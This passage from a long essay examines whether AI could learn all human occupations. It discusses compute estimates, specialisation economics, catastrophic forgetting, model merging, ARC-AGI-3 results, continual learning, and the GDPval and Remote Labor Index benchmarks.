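Compute is part of this obstacle. If an AI needed a million hours of practice to learn a surgeon's touch, the practice would take 3.6e24 FLOP at the same brain speed. That is ten times as much as the shared learning, and it would increase the gap between separate copies from 0.08 to about 1 order of magnitude. A thousand robots could collect the million hours in six weeks if they could practise day and night on something that resembled a patient, but building the robots and finding something safe to practise on might take years.

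Collective knowledge is the hardest to classify. Collins uses the rules of language as an example, but language models have learned to write fluently from text alone. Taber's review of Collins's book (2013) describes individuals as like parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. A model trained on a society's writing can evidently learn a good deal of that knowledge too. Membership in a group is less necessary than Collins's account suggests for learning conventions that the group has written down or displayed in its writing.

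Other conventions are local and keep changing. A new nurse has to learn which details this ward's doctors want at the end of a shift, and when it is acceptable to wake one of them. Colleagues teach this mostly by correcting mistakes, and they may not notice that they are teaching. An AI would need to join the group so that colleagues could correct it, and it would need a way to retain the corrections, which current systems may lack. Training it with more compute beforehand wouldn't teach it what the ward will expect next month.

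The effective FLOP gap should therefore include the computation needed to learn from practice, but not the time spent waiting for recordings, robots or access to hospital wards. If people have already recorded most of the easiest fifth of paid work, AI could automate that fifth quickly, but automation of the rest could be delayed for years, even if the effective FLOP gap is close to zero.

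## Why each person learns one occupation and not all

Human careers show that one design of brain can learn any occupation, but not whether one brain could learn them all, because nobody has had time to try. In the worked example, learning 1,000 occupations takes 4 million hours, or about 44 working lives spent entirely on learning.

People may learn just one or two occupations only because they run out of time. If so, a machine that can run faster, or in many copies, can easily avoid this limit. But learning one skill may also weaken others, as the qualified London taxi drivers' weaker results on some memory tests suggest. In that case, a machine trained to do every job might have the same problem.

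### What a surgeon gains by only doing surgery

The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, explain specialisation without assuming differences in talent. In their model all workers start out identical, much as Adam Smith believed of the philosopher and the porter. Each worker divides the time for a task between learning it and doing it. Learning a skill takes the same time however often the worker later uses it, so it is most worthwhile for someone who uses the skill all day. A doctor who only does surgery becomes better at it than one who operates occasionally, partly through practice and partly because the full-time surgeon has more reason to keep studying it.

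Suppose that skill at a task grows with learning time raised to some power θ. A worker who divides the time sensibly then produces an amount proportional to the total time spent on the task, raised to the power 1 + θ. If n people share the tasks equally, each has n times as long for every task that remains, and

output per person is proportional to n^θ

With θ at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, four specialists produce twice as much per person as four people who each do everything.

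By itself, this would put everybody into one enormous team, but coordination costs prevent that. In Becker and Murphy's account, these costs include misunderstandings, shirking, and specialists who demand a bigger share because the others can't finish without them. A team should stop growing when one more specialist would add as much to these costs as to output. For example, most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Childhood cancers do have their own specialists, because detecting and treating them takes so much knowledge.

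Once an AI has learned to treat a rare liver disease, its developer can use that skill wherever a case turns up, so even a rarely needed skill can be worth learning. A system that knew all of paediatrics would also save parents the extra appointments. If time and coordination were the only reasons to specialise, an AI would have less reason to specialise than a person.

### More to learn than there used to be

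Knowledge keeps growing, while every new person starts with almost none of it. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that inventors can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower field, and that narrower inventors need larger teams. One of his examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

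Jones looked for this pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 55,000 of the inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

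Jones also compared fields. In 31 of 36, the average inventor got a first patent at about 29, even though some fields have more to learn than others. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones argues that people move between fields until the expected incomes are equal, so they have no reason to study much longer for one field than for another. In fields with more to learn, they therefore specialize more narrowly instead of starting later.

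Part of this uniformity may come from Jones's method. He counted only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which brings the averages closer together, although he got similar results with other age limits. The inventors whose ages he could find were also not a random sample.

The age at which the most successful people start has clearly risen. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their breakthroughs about 6 years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work tends to have less impact the further it moves from what they did before, whatever their field or career stage. Some of that drop in impact may reflect lost contacts and reputation rather than missing skills.

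### Medicine becomes many jobs

When an occupation becomes too large for one person to learn, its practitioners may specialise, as physicians did. Becker and Murphy estimate that probably no more than 15 percent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists. By the time they wrote, over 75 percent of American physicians specialised. A cardiologist and a dermatologist now start with the same medical degree but share little of their later training.

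No occupation takes a hundred years to learn, but people would divide one long before it did, which is a problem for the argument from the brain. The length of a training course therefore partly reflects where a profession drew its boundaries, rather than how hard the work would be for a machine. A specialty that suits a human trainee might combine reading scans, which a machine could learn from millions of stored images, with examining a frightened toddler, which the machine might do very badly.

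The objection is much weaker against an AI that learns as people do. If a job is small enough for a person to learn, it is small enough for an AI with a person's abilities, no matter why the job is that size. People have already divided the economy into jobs they can learn.

Suppose medicine would take 60,000 hours to learn as one job, and the profession splits it into three specialties of 20,000 hours each. In the worked example, a copy that learned the undivided job would raise the gap between separate copies from 0.08 to 0.20 orders of magnitude. Dividing the job brings the gap back to 0.08, although the total learning stays the same. Real specialties also share a common core, which every human doctor has to learn separately but a developer would have to teach only once.

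### Many skills in one network

If each copy of an AI learns a different job, the ability to learn any job may be enough for full automation. But each copy has to keep the knowledge it shares with the other copies while it trains for its own job, and neural networks often fail to do this.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many skills depend on the same weights. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that training on new data can overwrite weights that earlier tasks need. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a language model trained intensively on legal contracts might become worse at arithmetic.

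The damage is large in some models and barely noticeable in others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier findings that include drops of about 2 percent and about 10 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Sometimes the model still has the skill, but the new training has made it misjudge which task it is supposed to do.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on several language models and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, with equal or better results on the new task. They attribute this to the model training on its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports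 the same advantage on three language tasks and one robot task, and finds that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour much less for the same improvement. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in a small model learning to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities but taught the new one more slowly.

The most encouraging result for a system that has to learn one job after another comes from robotics. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained models forgot little when they learned a series of robot tasks by reinforcement learning. Forgetting was much greater with supervised training or with a small network of 12 million parameters. A series of robot tasks covers far less than 1,000 occupations, but the result suggests that a large amount of shared learning makes it easier to add later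 skills without losing earlier ones.

Developers can also counter forgetting directly by mixing old examples into the new training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes other methods, such as penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freezing some weights for each task and training the rest on the next one.

Rehearsing old material takes compute, but this would matter little for separate copies. If each copy spent an hour on old material for every hour of new learning, the gap between copies would rise only from 0.08 to 0.15 orders of magnitude. For a single system that learned everything in sequence, rehearsal could take a prohibitive amount of compute. If it learned 1,000 occupations of 4,000 hours each and repeated all the earlier ones in full every time it added another, it would need about 2 billion hours instead of 4 million. A sensible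 developer would instead rehearse a small sample or train on all the occupations together, either of which would take far less compute.

### Merging separately trained skills

Patel suggests that copies could learn different jobs and then pool their skills, which requires a way to combine networks. *Expert Merging* (2025) describes a simple one. A developer subtracts the original model's weights from each specialist's weights to find what the specialist training changed. Adding these changes from several specialists to the original weights produces one model with some of the skills of each.

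The results of merging depend on details that have little to do with the skills themselves. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) merged specialist models in five areas, including mathematics, code and safety. Simple averaging worked much worse when the specialists had trained for too long, but methods that discard many of the weight changes before merging worked best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point.

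It is also unclear whether merging is better than training one model on everything. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a language model for a company's internal use, reports that joint reinforcement learning on three kinds of reward failed to maintain all the skills. Merging specialist models worked, and the developers could add a skill by training one more specialist instead of rebalancing the whole training mixture. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that both approaches worked. The merged models mostly kept the specialists' abilities, while joint training also produced new ones, apparently because training on one task improved performance on others.

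*Selecting and Merging* (2025) found a different trade-off in models that pick out names and other key terms in text. Merged models did worse than jointly trained ones on familiar subjects but generally did best on unfamiliar ones. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), ordinary merging tended to recover one skill at the expense of another. The researchers had to give the separate branches extra training on a mixture of the skills to keep mathematics, coding and instruction-following close to specialist level.

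These experiments combine only a few skills, and interference could become much worse with hundreds. They therefore don't show that one model can combine the skills of every occupation, although separate copies could each learn a different occupation instead.

### Is a narrow system always cheaper?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general AI as a large collection of specialised services, including services that develop new services, instead of a single general learner. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations in parallel because none of these requires much knowledge of the others. Drexler sees little benefit in merging them inside one machine.

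He pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles, with broader services as larger tiles. When a new task falls in a gap, a development service builds a system to fill it, so the first use takes longer. He also points out that a single network can divide labour among its parts. One translation system had thousands of small "expert" networks and sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts developed specialities during training without anyone assigning them.

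Such a collection could meet Davidson's definition of full automation, but something still has to learn each new job, and in Drexler's model that is the development service. If the service can produce a competent tax adviser from about as much experience as a human trainee gets, conclusion A still holds. If it needs a million worked examples for every new job, the remaining jobs could be expensive to automate. Drexler's model moves the ability to learn from the system that does the job to the process that builds it, but does not establish what that ability costs.

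A stronger claim is that narrow systems are always cheaper to train than a general one, so anyone who wants to automate three tasks should train three systems. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task, because tasks can compete for a network's capacity.

For a single task the claim is often true. A chess program needs almost nothing that a child learns before starting school. It stops being true when many tasks require the same foundations. Let x be the extra hours that each narrow system needs because it starts without any shared learning. Ignoring interference, sharing reduces the total cost when

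number of occupations × x > B

With 1,000 occupations and 100,000 hours of shared learning, the two approaches cost the same when x is 100 hours.

| Extra hours per narrow system (x) | 1,000 narrow systems, total hours | Shared learning plus 1,000 occupations, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.01 million | 4.1 million |
| 100 | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 4.1 million |
| 100,000 | 104 million | 4.1 million |

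A system that adds up invoices may need almost no shared learning, so x is close to zero. A legal adviser has to know a lot about language, money and people's motives before contract law makes sense, so x could be close to the whole of B. Interference makes sharing less attractive, and the resources needed to prevent it can be added to B.

The answer also depends on whether one counts total training or only the longest single run. If x is 1,000 hours, sharing saves 900,000 hours in total, but the longest narrow training takes only 21,000 hours, compared with 120,000 for a copy that starts with the shared learning. Davidson's framework uses the largest run, so by his measure the narrow systems would need less compute, even though they take more in total.

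Narrow systems can also be cheaper to run. The company model in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* matched the quality of a model about seven times larger at a fraction of the cost. For a task a firm performs millions of times a day, such savings could pay for a lot of separate training. A general system makes more sense for rare tasks, or for work that changes so often that a narrow system would soon be out of date.

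Drexler's 2019 report came out just before large language models showed how many services one system could provide. Developers now often combine the two approaches by adapting one pre-trained model for many narrower roles. In a 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, Drexler describes even the generalist as having a specialised role in this arrangement.

The company's model was an adaptation of this kind, so its developers did not have to pay again for the general training it started from. A fair comparison between narrow and general systems would include the cost of that training, divided among all the models built on it.

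## What an AI would need to match human learning

Spreading the cost of shared learning over a thousand occupations saves little if an AI still needs enormous amounts of practice to learn each one. Premise 3 is that developers could build an AI that learns as well as people do, and premise 4 is that its training costs would be split between shared and job-specific learning in the same way as a person's. Testing these premises requires measuring how well AI learns, but most benchmarks measure only what it can already do.

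### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a way to separate the two in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to apply that experience to the new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

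A high test score can hide poor learning ability. Suppose two systems each answer 90 percent of tax questions correctly, but one studied 1,000 worked examples and the other studied 10 million. If the tax law changes, the first might need a few hundred new examples and the second a few million, which may not exist. Chollet warns that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still barely generalise.

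*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses Chollet's definition of intelligence and doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word. That may be right, but the argument about jobs depends only on the ability to learn.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel and Sutskever discuss several ways people learn better than models. People need fewer examples, they can learn from ordinary instruction without a reward designed for the task, and their skills hold up better in new situations. They also keep learning as they work. An AI that matched people in all four ways could presumably learn an occupation from about as much experience as a human trainee gets.

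### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best-known test of learning from little experience is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

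The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 percent of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience the AI needs but not how much computation.

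The foundation reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person can solve every game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness lets the model write notes and carry them from one move to the next. Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

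| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the provider's harness than with maximum effort on the standard one. The weights are the same in both cases, so Astra could already work out nearly all the games. But on the standard harness it presumably lost part of its reasoning after each move and had to reconstruct it from its notes.

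Which score is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The provider's harness seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because the human players had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

A harness can also inflate a score if its designers build in their own knowledge of the games. Before the release, researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses after seeing only three of the games. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. This objection applies much less to OpenAI's features, which are for long tasks in general.

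They don't explain most of Astra's success either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness, and tripling that would give only about 23 percent.

On the provider's harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even once it could solve the games.

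But the action count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out any practice the model had on similar games during training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving one of the foundation's older puzzles, used the correct code for the colours without being given it. The foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes practice less useful but can't rule out its influence.

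The games are also small. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and a person can finish one in about 20 minutes. The average occupation in the worked example takes 4,000 hours, which is 12,000 times as long. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, the result is good evidence that an AI can learn something new from no more experience than a person needs, at least when the task is short and well defined.

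### A hundred million words and eleven trillion

Language models need far more words than children do to learn a language. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as the child encounters.

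The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages. In the interview, Sutskever says a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it "much more deeply". Children also learn from what they see and touch. LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text. But blind children learn to talk and reason too, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words.

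If an AI needed this much extra experience only for the learning that jobs share, further jobs would not be expensive to add. But if it also needed 100,000 times as much experience as an adult to learn each occupation, the average occupation would require 400 million hours, or 200,000 years of full-time work. Few occupations have anything like that much experience on record, so a developer who could afford the computation might still have no way to get the experience.

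Astra's results suggest that the amount of text a model needs in pre-training is a poor predictor of how much experience it needs to learn a new task. Chollet's measure accounts for this by counting everything the model learned beforehand as prior knowledge. But nobody has shown that a model can learn a whole occupation with the same efficiency.

### An employee who forgets every conversation

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was the main thing keeping AI from working like an employee. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which he found impressive, but they didn't improve with feedback as his human editors did.

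Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. Normally a student blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In his analogy, the student instead has to leave after the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for a new student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks no student would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became, but it was the only way users could teach a language model.

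He did find that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained what was wrong, the model's next suggestion was often good, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his taste. He estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily and quickly as a person.

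Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with part of this in a reply below the essay. He thought a fairly simple combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use. In software engineering, he thought models were held back more often by confusion or by working poorly on their own than by failing to learn on the job. Patel's experience may therefore reflect the limits of 2025 products more than the limits of the training methods.

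Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, found the same weakness using tests based on ones psychologists give to people. They divided human cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, but both got zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a story, a procedure or a user's correction and using it later. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists zero for both models on every part of this ability.

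In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. With equal weights, a model could score 90 percent overall and remember nothing from one session to the next. He also argues that models use long contexts and searches of stored documents to "fake persistence".

But faked persistence may be enough for some jobs. A context window is the text that a model can use at once, and several developers offer windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A model that can also summarise older material and look up its notes could probably remember a customer's preferences for years. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that are now over a year old. Astra's results show how much better a model can do when its software preserves more of its reasoning.

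The material for a whole occupation is much harder to fit in the context window. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 4,000 hours would read 60 million words, 80 times as many as the window holds. Much of that would not be worth keeping, but the model has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. Patel found that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, often undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

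The alternative is to change the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and then train on that material. When it later answered questions without seeing the passage, its accuracy was 47 percent, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But it did worse on earlier passages as it studied new ones. The robot experiments described earlier suggest that this problem may be manageable, at least for a short series of related tasks.

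An AI that learns by changing its weights uses training compute for each occupation, which adds to c. An AI that learns through its context uses no training compute, so c is zero by Davidson's measure, but its owner pays to process the notes every time it works. Learning this way can still be expensive. At 99.9 percent, Astra cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

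### Instructions, rewards and the same two bugs

A senior researcher can teach a junior one by talking about the work and showing them some code. The junior picks up a way of thinking without a score for each attempt. In the interview, Patel contrasts this with training a model, which often requires a custom set of problems that a computer can mark.

According to Sutskever, this kind of training is inefficient because feedback comes late. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is graded. People can tell much earlier that they are going wrong. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that the last move was bad, and a teenager learning to drive can feel how badly they are driving. Researchers call a system that makes such judgements a value function.

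*ARC-AGI-3*, written before Astra, says that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Both are expensive to provide. Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions, which weakens the case for the first condition. Its success is weaker evidence against the second, because the games make it obvious when the player has completed a level, whereas a manager may never find out whether a different decision would have been better.

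Premise 4 is in doubt as long as developers have to build practice environments for each skill, such as using Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Patel observing that people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, building these environments is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

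That seems too simple, because a firm may want a model that can use Excel this year even if a later one could teach itself. The compute gap would also leave out much of what these environments cost, since that money goes to experts' time rather than computation.

Skills also have to keep working when the situation changes. In 2025, Sutskever gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He finds it hard to reconcile such failures with the models' excellent test results, and suspects that companies unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests. Newer models may avoid this particular loop. Astra's score on private games is evidence that it can cope with novelty, but a mistake in those games only adds a few moves. An employer would also want to know how often the AI makes serious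 mistakes ten months into the job.

### Does more compute make a better learner?

Davidson's framework leaves out the discovery of a fundamentally different way of building AI. He used his judgment to adjust his final forecast for jumps in progress that a narrow compute gap can't represent, and for delays in training and deployment. The middle 80 percent of that forecast for the time from partial to full automation runs from 0.3 to 20 years, a wider range than his simulations gave.

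More compute can make up for some kinds of inefficient learning. Sutskever says a model can learn anything without a value function that it could learn with one, only more slowly. Greenblatt similarly thinks current AI differs from people in degree. In his view, it is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. He thinks developers will partly compensate by adding practice environments, using more computation for each piece of feedback, and giving millions of copies the skills one model learns.

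But Greenblatt also gives a reason to think compute is not the main thing missing. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3e23 FLOP, close to the worked example's figure for shared learning. In June 2025 he expected training runs of 1e27 FLOP soon, which is over 3,000 times as much. He argues that if developers could match the best human learners with a similar amount of computation, they would almost immediately have vastly superhuman AI. They don't have it, so either they lack the method, or a machine needs much more computation than a brain to learn as much from each experience.

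The history of Chollet's tests also suggests that some abilities depend on the method. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, as of March 2026, language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles, despite years of growth in pre-training. Scores rose sharply only after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. These models were built on earlier ones, so the new method still relied on the earlier investment. In Davidson's framework, the new method would count as better algorithms.

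Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He thinks human learning points to "some machine learning principle" that he has ideas about but won't discuss publicly. Testing such a principle might not take much compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper whose experiments each used at most 64.

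An undisclosed idea is not evidence anyone can check. But if Sutskever is right, the largest training runs could use more and more compute for years without producing a human-like learner, and then a small experiment could produce one.

### A brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues for an extreme version of this in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. He starts from the same observation as premise 1. The world's 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can figure out how. People can also learn to operate a new kind of robot without a new brain design. Byrnes expects a single AI design to learn new jobs in the same way, without humans or other AIs adapting it to each one.

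Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become this kind of AI. In his view, they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. Children do more than imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes points out that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not create one.

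He thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that researchers have yet to discover. He guesses that a developer could use it to train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. If the comparison is with the largest training run of the time, which used 3e24 FLOP, the new AI would need about 3e21 FLOP. That is slightly below the range for shared learning implied by Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's speed, so his guess is very optimistic but not absurd.

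Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to seem unimportant until it is nearly finished. An AI that has to build up its understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, has no human-level language to draw on while it learns. He thinks that once it can do impressive intellectual work, reaching superintelligence would take zero to two years and at most about 30 person-years of research. He can't think of an obstacle that would let the AI do such work but then delay superintelligence for long.

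If language models automated a fifth of all work first, nearly all the delay before Byrnes's learner would be time spent waiting for someone to have the necessary idea. Dividing a narrow compute gap by a growth rate would therefore not predict when the learner would arrive.

Critics of the essay reply that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. Modern language models also have a simple core, which an expert could explain in a short guide, but turning it into useful products took years. Developers could combine a new learning method with language models, which would probably be useful well before the new method worked on its own. Researchers with enormous computers would probably get a wasteful version working before anyone made the method efficient enough to run on one graphics card.

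Patel expects continual learning to arrive this way. He predicts that a "broken early version" will appear before anything that learns like a person, because companies have good reasons to release improvements quickly. By late 2025, he thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but a human-level version could take another 5 to 10 years. The route is even more gradual in the scenario *AI 2027*, where a company updates its model weekly, and later daily, with data from the model's own work.

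This reply is convincing for better memory, which developers can add to existing systems in stages. It is less convincing if the missing piece is a new way of learning from each experience, which might not combine well with current models. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts somewhat against Byrnes, since it came from a company improving its existing models rather than from an obscure new paradigm. But he expects language models to fail at long, open-ended projects such as founding and running a company, and a 20-minute game with a fixed goal can't test that.

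## Whether partial automation needs a human-like learner

AI companies already sell systems that do paid work, although nobody has shown that these systems can learn an occupation as people do. Premise 5 is that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks is already close to having that ability, and the claim that the compute gap is narrow depends on this premise. If developers can reach 20 percent through memorised knowledge, task-by-task training or answers that are easy to check, then the compute needed for the weaker AI (A in the earlier formula) can be far below the compute needed for shared learning (B), making the gap wide.

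Researchers could test premise 5 directly by giving an AI at the 20 percent mark the instruction and practice that a human trainee gets for an occupation the AI can't do. If the AI became competent, premise 5 would be true of that AI. Without such a test, the evidence has to come from what existing systems can do and how they acquired those abilities.

### Strengths that don't require learning

Davidson's example of the pocket calculator also counts against premise 5, because a calculator does sums better than people but can't learn anything.

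His *Takeoff speeds report* lists further reasons why AI is stronger at some tasks than others. AI tends to be stronger when a task mainly needs a large memory, resembles the material the model trained on, has plenty of recorded examples, or has answers that are much easier to check than to find. Computers also don't sleep or lose concentration. Developers build specialised systems for some tasks and not for others, and mistakes matter less when drafting an email than when driving a car.

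Several of these advantages make up for learning badly. A model that needs a million examples to learn bookkeeping can become a good bookkeeper if firms have a million sets of accounts. It would fail to learn an occupation with only a few hundred recorded examples.

Within a single domain, AI can cross the human range quickly. About 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur at Go from the best player in the world. Davidson estimates that each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range takes 4 to 9 doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Going from just below professional standard to the top takes 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. If all paid work were like Go, the gap would be narrow with or without a human-like learner. It would be wide if mastering Go, contract law and plumbing took very different amounts of compute.

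### One system in 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how well single AI models do the work of many occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of American GDP. Within these sectors, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

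For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed with each other 29 percent of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in about 39 percent. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2, although the company was evaluating its own model on its own test.

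Workers in the 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, out of roughly $10 trillion in wages for all American workers. Multiplying that 30 percent share by GPT-5.2's 70.9 percent gives 21 percent of pay, but this doesn't establish that AI has already reached the 20 percent mark.

But GDPval leaves out much of what people in those occupations do, including physical work, tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge or a firm's own software, and tasks that involve talking to other people. Its requests also contain all the necessary context. When the researchers cut them to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. In a real job, working that out is often a large part of the task. On the other hand, the multiplication leaves out anything AI can do in the hundreds of other occupations.

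GDPval also does not test learning. The model gets one attempt at each task, nobody corrects it, and it never has to apply what it learned from one task to a similar task later. A high score shows very broad competence, which a developer could have produced with human-like learning or with an enormous amount of practice.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. The researchers bought finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and gave the agents the original briefs and files. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, animation and video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

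Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a majority thinks its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

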